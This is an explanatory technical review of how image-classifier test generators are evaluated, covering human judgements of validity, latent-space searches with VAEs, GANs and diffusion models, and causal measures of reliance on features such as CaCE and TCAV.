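Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge the output of five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixel values directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations (Dunn and colleagues' method) work inside a generative model. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector outline and bends the curves. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from MNIST 5s and 100 from SVHN 5s, and four of them also produced 20 from ImageNet images of pizza.

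The study used 220 crowdworkers, two for each image, and discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of images that people found valid, followed by the percentage of those valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
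| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

Most of the images were valid, but many had changed class. The clearest case is Sinvad's house numbers, where 90 percent of the images looked like house numbers but only 9 percent of those still showed a 5. The classifier may well have been right to change its answer on the other valid images.

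Riccio and Tonella also ran two automatic filters on the same images: Dola and colleagues' filter and SelfOracle, which needs no dataset of invalid examples. SelfOracle fits a curve to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training images and uses it to set a threshold that only a chosen fraction of those errors, here 0.01 percent, would exceed. The filters agreed with people 78 percent of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

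But people found 819 of the 914 images valid, so a filter that accepted everything would have agreed with them 90 percent of the time. Of the 95 images that people rejected, the filter of Dola and colleagues caught 40 and SelfOracle caught 29. Neither caught any in MNIST or ImageNet. On DeepXplore's MNIST images, Dola and colleagues' filter accepted all 18 that people rejected and rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted. Both filters measure how closely an image resembles the training data. The study gives little reason to use them in place of human judgement of validity, and they don't check whether the label is preserved.

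### Why reported failures are the least reliable labels

A generator that rarely changes an image's class can still produce many false failures. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 altered images have changed class and that the classifier labels all 30 correctly. If it also mislabels 50 of the other 970, a tester who expects the original labels will count 80 failures, 30 of which are correct answers. A better classifier that mislabels only 10 would produce 40 failures, three quarters of them false.

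*DILLEMA* (2025) reports a similar gap for its generator, which combines language models with a diffusion model. People confirmed the label of 99.7 percent of 300 generated images, but they judged only 82.7 percent of the misclassified images to be valid. Any estimate of label preservation should therefore come from the reported failures, not from all generated images.

Newer filters check the label directly. *VLTest* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. Its filter raised the share of altered images that kept the same correct answer from 86.5 to 95.4 percent, but it also discarded about 9 percent of the images that met this condition.

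In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026), a language model adds details to a caption, such as a teacup for a dragonfly to sit on. An image generator then draws the scene, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there. In a comparison, the detector agreed with people on 521 of 699 images. It passed 79 images in which people did not see the object and rejected 99 in which they did. From the images that pass, the program keeps the one with the highest loss on another classifier. This selection is likely to favour images where the object is missing, so wrong labels may explain some of the 45-point fall in accuracy that Sivakumar and colleagues report, though probably not most of it.

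For now, the safest procedure is to have people check every reported failure, or a random sample if there are too many. This removes the false failures but doesn't find the cases Tramèr and colleagues describe, where the class changed and the classifier missed it, so the sample should also include some tests the classifier passed.

### Are invalid images useless?

Dola and colleagues argue that invalid tests waste the effort of developers, who have to sort through them and may give up on test generators. Invalid tests can also make testing look more thorough than it is. In one example, adding invalid images raised neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, from 69 to 81 percent. Maryam and colleagues add that images that can't occur in the real world provide little information about a classifier's defects.

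These are good reasons to leave invalid images out of an error rate. If a picture shows no digit, none of the ten possible answers is right, so it makes no sense to count the classifier's answer as a misclassification. These reasons don't apply to images that are merely unfamiliar or unrealistic, like the implant and the palace, because those have a right answer.

Even a meaningless image can reveal a fault in the larger system. An animal classifier will label a photograph of a car as some animal because it has no way to decline. Weiss and colleagues say a medical system should ask a human expert about a scan with an implant, report probabilities for an ambiguous scan, and refuse to answer and raise an alert if the picture isn't an ultrasound scan. Dola and colleagues suggest placing a detector in front of the classifier to reject unsuitable inputs, and testing that detector requires invalid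 images. The right response to these images is a refusal, so testers should keep them in a separate test set and measure how often the system refuses.

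## Searching a generative model's latent space for failures

A misclassified test image is only useful if people can tell what it shows. A grid of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey allows about $10^{1888}$ different images, and nearly all of them look like static, so a program that searches freely among them for images that fool a classifier will almost always find static. Pixel attacks avoid this by making only small changes to a real picture. Searching a latent space allows larger changes, because the program alters a latent code and the decoder turns the result into an image.

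*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) compared searching over pixel values with searching over a VAE's latent codes. The goal of both searches was an image with a chosen level of "surprise", a measure of how unusual the classifier's internal activations are compared with those on its training images. Each search started from random numbers, added noise to one number at a time and kept each change that brought the surprise closer to the target. Both came about equally close to the target, but the pixel search produced static, while the latent search produced something that looked like a handwritten digit.

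This comparison rests on a few images judged by eye, but the difference has a clear explanation. Dozens of neighbouring pixels have to change together to form a pen stroke, and the surprise score doesn't reward a program for drawing one. In a VAE, changing one latent coordinate alters many pixels at once, in a way the decoder learned from real digits.

Mixing two images shows the same thing. Averaging the pixel values of a 4 and a 7 gives two faint, overlaid digits, while averaging their latent codes and decoding the result tends to give a single shape somewhere between the two.

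### The SINVAD search

SINVAD stands for "Search-based Input space Navigation using Variational AutoencoDers". Its VAE for MNIST has codes of 400 numbers, and the search is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them:

1. **Encode.** Take a test image $x_0$ and compute its code, $E(x_0)$.
2. **Mutate.** Make a population of new codes by adding random noise to $E(x_0)$.
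3. **Decode.** Turn each new code into an image.
4. **Score.** Run the classifier under test on each image and compute its fitness, where lower is better.
5. **Select.** Keep the codes with the lowest fitness, combine pairs of them, add a little more noise and return to step 3.

To combine two codes, the program cuts both at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the last part of the other. Cutting (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) in the middle gives (1, 2, 7, 8).

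The fitness function determines what the search looks for. To find an image that is as close as possible to the original but receives a different label, Kang and colleagues use

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } f(x) = f(x_0), \\ \|E(x) - E(x_0)\| & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's label. Suppose the search starts from a 4 and produces three new images. The classifier labels one of them "4" and the other two "9", and the codes of those two lie at distances of 12 and 7 from the original code. Their fitness values are infinity, 12 and 7, so the last image is the best. Later rounds try to find a "9" that lies even closer to the original 4.

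The algorithm needs only the classifier's outputs, so a tester can use it without access to the weights. The tester can run a different test by changing only the fitness function.

### Images on the boundary

The fitness function above should lead to images near the classifier's decision boundary, where two classes have almost the same score. Kang and colleagues checked this by randomly switching off some of the classifier's neurons and measuring how much its scores varied. The standard deviation, summed over the ten digits, was 0.75 for the generated images and 0.14 for ordinary test images.

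A longer follow-up, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), measured the gap between the two highest softmax scores. The gap averaged 0.06 for generated digits and 0.996 for ordinary ones. With ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the averages were 0.04 for generated images and 0.20 for ordinary ones.

These results show that the search works, but they show little about the classifier. The program looks for the smallest move that changes the label, so it will stop near the boundary. It would be more interesting to know whether the boundary is in the right place, which depends on what people see in the images.

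The follow-up study therefore recruited about 300 people for digits and another 300 for handwritten letters. They rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled the original class and the rival class. Each of 100 original images appeared in four versions: unaltered, altered by SINVAD, and altered by each of two pixel attacks, one of them FGSM. An image counted as confusing if its two ratings were close. SINVAD's version was the most confusing of the four for 55 percent of the digits and 58 percent of the letters.

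An image of static would also get two similar ratings, but both would be low. The ratings for SINVAD's digits added up to 6.12 on average, close to the 6.24 for real digits, so people recognised something in them.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the latent space matches human perception better than pixel space does, and the ratings support this. But the same result makes the images less useful for finding errors, because a confusing image has no single correct label. The images are better suited to checking how a classifier handles ambiguity than to counting its mistakes.

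### Comparing two networks and finding mixed-up labels

The same search can look for images on which two classifiers disagree, which is called differential testing. If $N$ and $N'$ are the two networks and $c$ is the label that $N'$ gives to the original image, the fitness is infinite as long as $N$ also outputs $c$. Otherwise it is

$$\left(2 + N_c(x) - N'_c(x)\right)\,\|E(x) - E(x_0)\|,$$

where $N_c(x)$ and $N'_c(x)$ are the two networks' scores for class $c$. The multiplier is small when $N$ has abandoned the original label and $N'$ is still confident in it. With scores of 0.1 and 0.9, it is 1.2. If both scores are 0.4, it is 2. An image at distance 10 with the first pair of scores (fitness 12) therefore beats one at distance 7 with the second (fitness 14).

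Kang and colleagues used this method to compare two classifiers of house numbers. They suggested that if, for example, many of the resulting images had grey backgrounds, a tester might infer that one network has trouble with them. They showed only a few examples and described the results as "far from conclusive". If an image has a single correct label and the networks disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, but people still have to decide which one.

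Their most practical experiment concerns errors in the training labels. The search starts from images of one class, such as 0, and tries to reach a target class, such as 1. It often fails, and its success rate measures how easily the classifier confuses the two. To test whether this rate could reveal faulty labels, they took pairs of classes that are normally easy to tell apart, mixed up the labels of a growing share of the training images in those pairs, and trained a new classifier for each share.

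With up to 10 percent of the labels mixed up, the search's success rate had an average correlation of 0.88 with the amount of mixing for digits, compared with only 0.53 for the error rate on ordinary test images. For the small ImageNet photographs, with pairs such as spiders and Siamese cats, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. When 20 percent or more of the labels were wrong, the error rate on ordinary test images tracked the amount of mixing almost as well as the search's success rate did.

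This use also avoids much of the oracle problem, because the tester compares success rates and doesn't need the correct label of each generated image. But the researchers had a series of classifiers to compare, including one trained on clean labels, and a developer usually has only one classifier. To notice a problem, the developer would have to know how easily the search normally gets from 0 to 1, or see that it gets from 0 to 1 more easily than from 4 to 9.

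### Changing a generator's inner layers

SINVAD changes only the code that enters the decoder. Dunn and colleagues, whose palace and castle experiment appears in the previous section, also change the numbers passed between the layers of a GAN's generator. The early layers mostly control large-scale properties such as the shape and position of objects, and the later ones control edges, colours and materials. Changing several layers lets the search vary the image in more ways than changing the input alone.

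If $G_i$ is layer $i$ of the generator and $o_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before it, the altered output is

$$o_i = G_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i.$$

All the added numbers $p_i$ start at zero, which gives the original image. The program then uses the gradient to adjust them until the classifier prefers a chosen wrong class $t$ by a margin $m$. It minimises

$$L(p) = \max_{k \neq t} s_k - s_t + m,$$

where $s_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, and stops when $L(p)$ is negative. A limit on the total size of the changes, $\|p\|_2 < \epsilon$, is meant to preserve the correct label. Unlike SINVAD, this method needs access to the classifier's weights to compute the gradient.

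The generator was BigGAN, which produces ImageNet-style pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. Dunn and colleagues changed only the first six of its 18 layers, because they wanted differences that people could name. Each test took about 0.8 minutes.

The palace classifier was one of eight that they trained to tell two classes apart by an irrelevant feature. They chose several hundred images for each by hand, sometimes with deliberately wrong labels, and checked on separate images that the classifier had learned the bias. They then generated 200 tests per classifier, half from each class, and counted how often the feature visibly changed in the expected direction.

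| Planted rule | Tests starting from the first class | Tests starting from the second class |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |
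| Alp if the colours are strong, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd if the tongue is in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if not | 69% | 11% |

Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low figures. The classifier may have learned a different pattern that accompanied the planted feature, so the feature itself did not have to change. The generator may also be bad at making the change. For example, the search on the fruit classifier often removed leaves from oranges but rarely added them to lemons, probably because BigGAN seldom generates lemons with leaves. Either explanation could apply to the mug, since the generator would have to move the handle to the other side.

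A low percentage can still be useful, because a tester who looks through 100 image pairs may notice the same odd change in 15 of them. But some changes would probably occur without any planted fault. Volcanoes may have duller colours than alps, so pushing a picture of an alp towards "volcano" could dull its colours even with a sound classifier. A fair detection rate would subtract the percentage found with an unbiased classifier. Dunn and colleagues ran the same pairs of classes on a highly accurate ImageNet classifier, EfficientNet-B4, and found at least 200 failing tests for each pair. The differences between the images didn't follow any simple rule like those in the table, but the team compared the images only by eye.

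This second experiment also shows a limit of the method. It easily generates images of palaces that the classifier mislabels, but people may be unable to name the feature that caused the mistake, in which case the developer doesn't know what to fix.

### Do these tests find different faults from pixel attacks?

Dunn and colleagues tested whether pixel attacks and generated tests expose the same weakness. They took generated tests that had fooled EfficientNet-B4 and gave them to classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks. If the weakness were the same, this training should have helped equally against both.

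One of these robust classifiers labelled 56 percent of the pixel-based tests correctly but only 27 percent of the generated ones. A second scored 53 and 24 percent. The gap was smaller for tests that had originally fooled an ordinary ResNet-50. On those, the first classifier scored 36 and 25 percent, and the second scored 32 and 22 percent.

Dunn and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of test find different faults. They are probably right, but the generated tests could also just be harder. These tests change the images far more, and about 20 percent of the resulting images may no longer match their original labels. If so, even a perfect classifier would score only about 80 percent. A better control would be to test another ordinary classifier on both sets. If it also did much worse on the generated images, the gap would have little to do with training against pixel attacks.

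The group's earlier study, *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, provides more direct evidence. It found that classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks were more robust to changes in fine details such as edges and textures, but less robust to changes in large-scale properties such as an object's shape. Classifiers trained this way therefore still need to be tested with larger, visible changes.

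### Grouping failures on traffic signs

A search can produce thousands of misclassified images, too many to study one by one. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) train a conditional VAE, search its latent space for failures, and group the failures by clustering their latent codes.

The method was tested on photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. The decoder receives the type of sign separately, so the 16-number code can describe properties such as brightness and size. The search draws a random code and applies PGD, the method used in pixel attacks, to the code instead of the pixels. It takes 20 steps and can change each number by at most 0.5.

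Speth and colleagues generated 2,000 images per sign, 86,000 in all, in about seven minutes. The classifier got 76 percent of them wrong, compared with 8 percent of images from random codes. For a more accurate classifier, the failure rates were 44 and 2 percent. Using the gradient also makes the search much faster. They report that their method generates 10,000 digits in less than 30 seconds. The earlier method in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020), which searches for images that make the classifier uncertain, takes nearly an hour by their account.

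The failure rate was 2.6 percent for "no entry" and 15.8 percent for "stop", which have distinctive designs, but 99.9 percent for the sign that warns of cyclists. The rate tended to be higher for signs with few training images. The classifier may be weak on these signs, or the VAE, which was also trained on few examples of them, may draw them badly. Speth and colleagues use the sign type supplied to the decoder as the correct label, so if the classifier misidentifies a badly drawn sign, that counts as its mistake. The classifier did recognise all 43 signs when every number in the code was zero, which suggests that the decoder can draw a typical example of each.

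The clustering algorithm groups codes that lie close together and leaves out isolated ones. Decoding the centre of a cluster gives a typical failure for a person to inspect.

To test this, they trained a classifier with a known fault by giving wrong labels to training images with bright borders, about 10 percent of the total. They then looked for failures on the "no passing" sign. One cluster of 385 failures lay 0.41 from the average code of images with bright borders, and its centre decoded to a sign with bright surroundings. For the original classifier, no cluster was closer than 1.09.

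The method found the fault without being set up to look for brightness. But the researchers had chosen this fault partly because they knew that the VAE encoded brightness, so the test favoured the method. The search also contributed less than the clustering result might suggest. For a classifier with 30 percent faulty labels, about 1,000 of 2,000 random "no passing" images had bright borders before the search, and about 1,200 did after it. The method would miss a fault that involves something the VAE can't generate, or that never appears in its training images.

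### Comparing VAEs, GANs and diffusion models

SINVAD and the method of Dunn and colleagues use different generators, searches and classifiers, so their results don't show which type of generative model is best. Maryam and colleagues paired each of the three types with the same genetic search.

Each code's fitness is the margin described in the first section, the score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other. The search starts with 25 altered codes. In each round, it keeps the 10 codes with the lowest margins and replaces the other 15 with new combinations. If the best margin stops improving, the size of the random changes doubles, then resets once the margin improves. The program keeps every number in each code within the range observed for that model, because extreme codes can decode to meaningless images. The search stops as soon as a margin is negative, or after 250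 rounds.

The margin can guide the search before the label changes. A 4 whose margin has fallen from 0.83 to 0.14 is closer to a failure, but SINVAD's fitness would still be infinite. However, the margin doesn't reward staying close to the original image. SINVAD keeps searching for a smaller change after the label has flipped, while Maryam and colleagues stop at the first failure.

They started 100 searches for each model and task, and then 364 people assessed the misclassified images, two for each. An image counted as valid only if both assessors agreed that it belonged to the domain. For the MNIST VAE at the larger of two initial step sizes, the results were as follows:

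- The classifier correctly labelled 99 of the 100 starting images, so the search could use those.
- All 99 searches ended with a misclassified image.
- People judged 73 of these images to be valid. For the other 26, the assessors either agreed that the image was not a digit or disagreed with each other.
- Of the 73 valid images, 36 still had their original label.

The search succeeded every time, but only 36 percent of its results were clear mistakes by the classifier.

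The next table gives the same three counts for each model at the larger step size: misclassified images, valid ones, and valid ones that kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
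| ImageNet pizzas | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The GAN's lead over the VAE on MNIST is too small to mean much with about 100 images each. The diffusion model's advantage on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is much larger, but it comes from more than the type of model. The researchers adapted a version of Stable Diffusion already trained on other images to each task, while they trained the VAEs on the task's own training set. The diffusion model and the GANs, unlike the VAEs, also received the desired class throughout the search.

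The step size mattered as much as the model. With the smaller step, 99 searches of the MNIST VAE's latent space found only 4 failures, 2 of which were valid and kept their label. The number of failures therefore depends heavily on how far the search may go, and by itself is weak evidence of how robust the classifier is.

The same caution applies to newer methods. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, encode a starting image and another from a different class, then move the starting image's code up to halfway towards the other's. In their comparison, this changed the classifier's label at least once for every starting image, while SINVAD did so for 29 to 44 percent. But Duan and colleagues count every changed label as a failure, and halfway between a 4 and a 9 the correct label may have changed too. They also used a separate vision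 network to compare images, and their digits stayed closer to the originals than SINVAD's did, with an average distance of 0.11 against 0.13. That makes it less likely that the correct label changed, but a small difference in the strokes can turn a 4 into a 9.

### Why VAEs are enough for digits but struggle with photographs

Handwritten digits are simple images with black backgrounds, and they differ mainly in the shape, slant and thickness of a few strokes, so a small network can learn to draw them. A little blur rarely makes a digit unreadable. The MNIST VAE of Maryam and colleagues took six minutes to train, and its latent code has about half as many dimensions as the image has pixels.

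ImageNet photographs contain all kinds of fur, faces, shadows and backgrounds, and the VAE had to compress each photograph's 150,528 pixel values into a code of 512 numbers. Such a short code can't specify every fine detail, such as the position of each hair on a teddy bear, so the decoded images are much blurrier than is usual for a VAE. The classifier no longer recognises most of them, so the search can't use them as starting points. This is why the table shows only 14 misclassified teddy bears for the VAE.

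Those 14 searches needed only 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 6.6 for the diffusion model. Maryam and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of the VAE's latent space. The blur may be a simpler explanation, since a classifier that barely recognises a picture will change its prediction after almost any alteration.

The size of the code is only part of the problem. The CIFAR-10 VAE encoded each image's 3,072 pixel values as 1,024 numbers, and the classifier still failed to recognise most of its reconstructions. Speth and colleagues also gave up on CIFAR-100 because all of their conditional VAE's reconstructions were blurred.

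A more powerful VAE can reconstruct images with a much smaller loss of classifier accuracy. Kang and colleagues tested a classifier on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy was 67.4 percent on the originals, 32.6 percent on reconstructions from a simple VAE, and 59.5 percent on reconstructions from a very deep VAE. However, the very deep VAE takes a lot of compute to train, and these photographs were only 32 by 32 pixels.

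Diffusion models produce better photographs but take much longer. Generating a digit took the VAE 0.27 milliseconds and the diffusion model almost a second. A search that uses all 250 rounds generates 6,250 images, which takes less than two seconds with the VAE and about 1.7 hours with the diffusion model. The extra time did not help with digits, where the VAE produced three times as many valid failures with the original label. For photographs, a tester should first reconstruct some real images and check how many the classifier still recognises. If it recognises only 14 in 100, a better generator is worth the extra time.

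## Measuring reliance on a named feature

A latent-space search can find hundreds of misclassified palaces without showing which feature caused the mistakes. Often the tester already suspects one, such as the sky, and wants to know how much the classifier relies on it. The obvious approach, comparing the classifier's scores on images with and without that feature, can be badly misleading.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle detector trained on photographs in which the presence of cars has a correlation of 0.8 with the presence of bicycles. The detector may still have learned to ignore the cars, in which case editing them out would barely change its scores.

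Suppose that half of the photographs contain a car, half contain a bicycle, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Then 90 percent of the photographs with a car also contain a bicycle, compared with 10 percent of those without a car. A perfect bicycle detector therefore has an average score of 0.9 on photographs with a car and 0.1 on those without. The difference is 0.8, even though the detector doesn't rely on cars at all.

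### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues call a feature a "concept". They define the causal concept effect (CaCE) of a feature $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\right],$$

where $I$ is the image and $f(I)$ is the score for a chosen class. The $do$-operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, means that someone sets the feature instead of merely observing it. Without it, $\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid C=1]$ is the average score over photographs that happen to contain a car. With it, the average covers all the photographs, after someone has put a car into every one that lacked it. The perfect bicycle detector would average 0.5 with cars everywhere and 0.5 with cars nowhere, so the CaCE is zero.

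The definition assumes that one feature can be changed while all the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when features exclude each other. For example, giving a bald man long hair also changes whether he is bald. Some other features may be impossible to change on their own, even in principle.

Because CaCE is an average, opposite effects can also cancel out. If adding a car raises the bicycle score by 0.3 in half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, the CaCE is zero, although the classifier relies on cars in every photograph. A tester should therefore look at the individual differences too.

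### Two estimates from a VAE

Goyal and colleagues can't add a real car to existing photographs, so they use a conditional VAE that takes the feature and the class as inputs. They estimate the feature's effect in two ways.

The decoder-only estimate (Dec-CaCE) uses the decoder to generate two images from the same class and random code, one with the feature switched on and one with it switched off. The estimate is the difference between the classifier's scores on the two images, averaged over many codes.

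The encoder-based estimate (EncDec-CaCE) starts from a real image. The encoder turns it into a code, and the decoder produces a new image from that code with the feature flipped. The method then compares the classifier's scores on the two images. Researchers can therefore study particular images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

Both estimates depend on how well the VAE separates the features. The VAE is trained on the same kind of data as the classifier, so it might generate cars whenever it generates a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues expect their method to reduce this problem but probably not to remove it.

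### The coloured bars

To check the estimates against a known answer, Goyal and colleagues generated images that each contain one bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the feature is its colour, red or green. They could redraw any bar in the other colour and so compute the true effect exactly. The last two columns show the difference between average scores without any intervention, and the result of TCAV, a rival method.

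| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder-based | Plain averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The decoder-only estimate is close to the true effect in every row. The plain averages mostly reflect the make-up of the dataset. When 99 percent of red bars and 1 percent of green bars are horizontal, even a perfect classifier that ignored colour would give a difference of 0.98. The measured value of 1.00 therefore gives almost no information about whether the classifier relies on colour.

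A strong correlation doesn't always lead to reliance either. In another run, 90 percent of the horizontal bars and 10 percent of the vertical ones were red, but the network still learned to ignore colour when it had enough training data.

### How TCAV works

TCAV stands for "Testing with Concept Activation Vectors". It looks for a feature inside the network instead of editing images. The method, from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, has four steps:

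1. Collect images that show the feature, such as 30 pictures of striped things, along with some random images. Run them all through the network and record the activations in one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector.
3. For each image of a class $k$, such as zebras, compute how fast the class's logit $h_k$ rises as the activations move in the direction of $v$. This is the directional derivative, $\nabla h_k \cdot v$.
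4. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which the derivative is positive.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They keep a result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 on every image gives 1.00, just as a derivative of 10 would. Treating TCAV's 1.00 as an overestimate of 0.58 is therefore unfair, because the two numbers measure different things. The score of 0.76 for a classifier that ignores colour is a more serious problem.

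Correlated features can cause such scores. Suppose a layer has one number for orientation and another for colour, and the logit depends only on orientation, with a weight of 5. If red bars are more often horizontal, the vector for "red" may tilt slightly towards "horizontal", for example $(0.1, 0.995)$. The derivative is then $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ for every image, so the TCAV score is 1.00 even though colour has no effect. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) lists this kind of entanglement as a known weakness of concept vectors, which can also differ between layers and depend on where the feature appears in the image.

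The two approaches can disagree sharply on real photographs. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. For women, arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV score of the features tested, 0.995. But when a generative model gave arched eyebrows to young women the classifier had labelled unattractive, only 3.4 percent of the labels changed. Arched eyebrows might still raise the classifier's attractiveness score slightly in most cases, and TCAV would count each increase equally, regardless of its size.

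TCAV needs no generative model, so it is an easy way to find features worth testing. But it requires access to the network's activations, whereas the CaCE estimates need only the network's outputs.

### Why the encoder-based estimate falls short

With 99 and 1 percent, the encoder-based estimate is about half the true effect. In the last row of the table, the estimate is 0.04 and the true effect is 0.39, so a tester who did not know the true effect might have concluded that the classifier did not rely on colour.

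The obvious suspect is the comparison between an original image and a decoded one. If $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $\hat{x}'$ the version with the feature flipped, then

$$f(x) - f(\hat{x}') = \left[f(x) - f(\hat{x})\right] + \left[f(\hat{x}) - f(\hat{x}')\right].$$

Only the second bracket measures the effect of the flip. The first measures the damage done by encoding and decoding, which can be large, as it was for the teddy bears in the first section.

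However, this damage can't explain the shortfall for the bars. The plain averages differ by 1.00, so the classifier must have given nearly every original red bar a "horizontal" score close to 1 and nearly every green one a score close to 0. A reconstruction can't score higher than 1, so for red bars the first bracket can only be positive, which pushes the estimate up. The same argument applies in reverse to green bars.

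The problem must therefore be in the flipped images. Recolouring a real bar moved the score by 0.58 on average, but flipping the colour of an encoded bar moved it by only 0.30. The decoder can't be the only cause, because it worked well with random codes. The codes of real images probably still contained some information about the original colour or class, which the decoder partly restored. A tester can check for this by measuring the colour of the flipped bars.

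### Pasted objects, digits and faces

Goyal and colleagues next pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose these easily confused classes because the classifier did not rely on the object when the classes were easier to tell apart. When the object appeared in 99 percent of the bathrooms and 1 percent of the showers, the true effect was 0.69. The decoder-only estimate was 0.65, the encoder-based estimate was 0.35 and the plain difference was 0.84. With 60 and 40 percent, the true effect was 0.13 and the estimates, in the same order, were 0.15, 0.08 and 0.23. An object that never moves is easy for a VAE to learn, so these results may not carry over to cluttered street scenes.

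The encoder-based estimate worked much better on coloured MNIST digits, where each digit had its own typical colour. When digit and colour were most strongly linked, the true effect was 0.094, and the two VAE estimates were 0.097 and 0.099.

The face experiment used CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 properties, such as smiling or wearing glasses. The classifier was trained to tell men from women, and the feature was blonde hair. The true effect was unknown, so Goyal and colleagues used StarGAN, a GAN that alters existing photographs, to produce a reference value. When 99 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men in the training images were blonde, the reference was 0.52. The encoder-based estimate was 0.51, the decoder-only estimate 0.59 and the plain difference 0.75.

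The agreement between 0.52 and 0.51 is limited evidence because both numbers could contain the same error, as the reference also compares original photographs with generated ones. If both models slightly changed the make-up or the skin along with the hair, this would not be detectable from either number.

### Positive and null checks

With real photographs, the true effect is usually unknown, so Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. The first treats the class itself as the feature. Turning a 4 into a 9 should have a large effect on any decent digit classifier, and if it doesn't, the VAE is probably too weak. The second adds a dummy feature, assigned at random to half of the images, which should have no effect.

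They ran both checks on the coloured digits. The effect here is the average absolute change over ten class scores, which can't exceed 0.2 because a complete switch from one digit to another changes two of the ten scores by 1 each. The positive check gave 0.152 and the null check 0.003. Failing either check would suggest that the estimates are wrong, but they could still be wrong after passing both. The null check is particularly easy to pass, since a dummy that correlates with nothing can't show whether the VAE confuses features that do occur together.

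In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) use a stricter null check. They study programs that look for crimes and accidents in surveillance video. A diffusion model, guided by a graph of who did what and with what outcome, regenerates the numerical summary of the video that these detectors take as input. They then remove from the graph the chains of events that lead to an outcome, regenerate the input, and measure how much worse the detector performs than on an input regenerated from the full graph. Using this baseline instead of the original input removes the first bracket in the equation above.

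Removing the outcome chains lowered the AUC of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 points out of 100. Removing the same number of random items from the graph altered the regenerated input about as much, but changed the AUC by at most 1.5 points. The detectors were therefore responding to what was removed, not just to how much the input changed.

The same test exposed a faulty generator. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained the diffusion model to make its altered versions differ from the unaltered one, random removals lowered one detector's score by 42 points, while removing the outcome chains did not lower it. A generator trained to produce a contrast can create the effect it is supposed to measure. Even the successful version depended on training the graph's encoding to change sharply when outcome chains were removed, so the researchers don't interpret the result as cleanly removing a concept.

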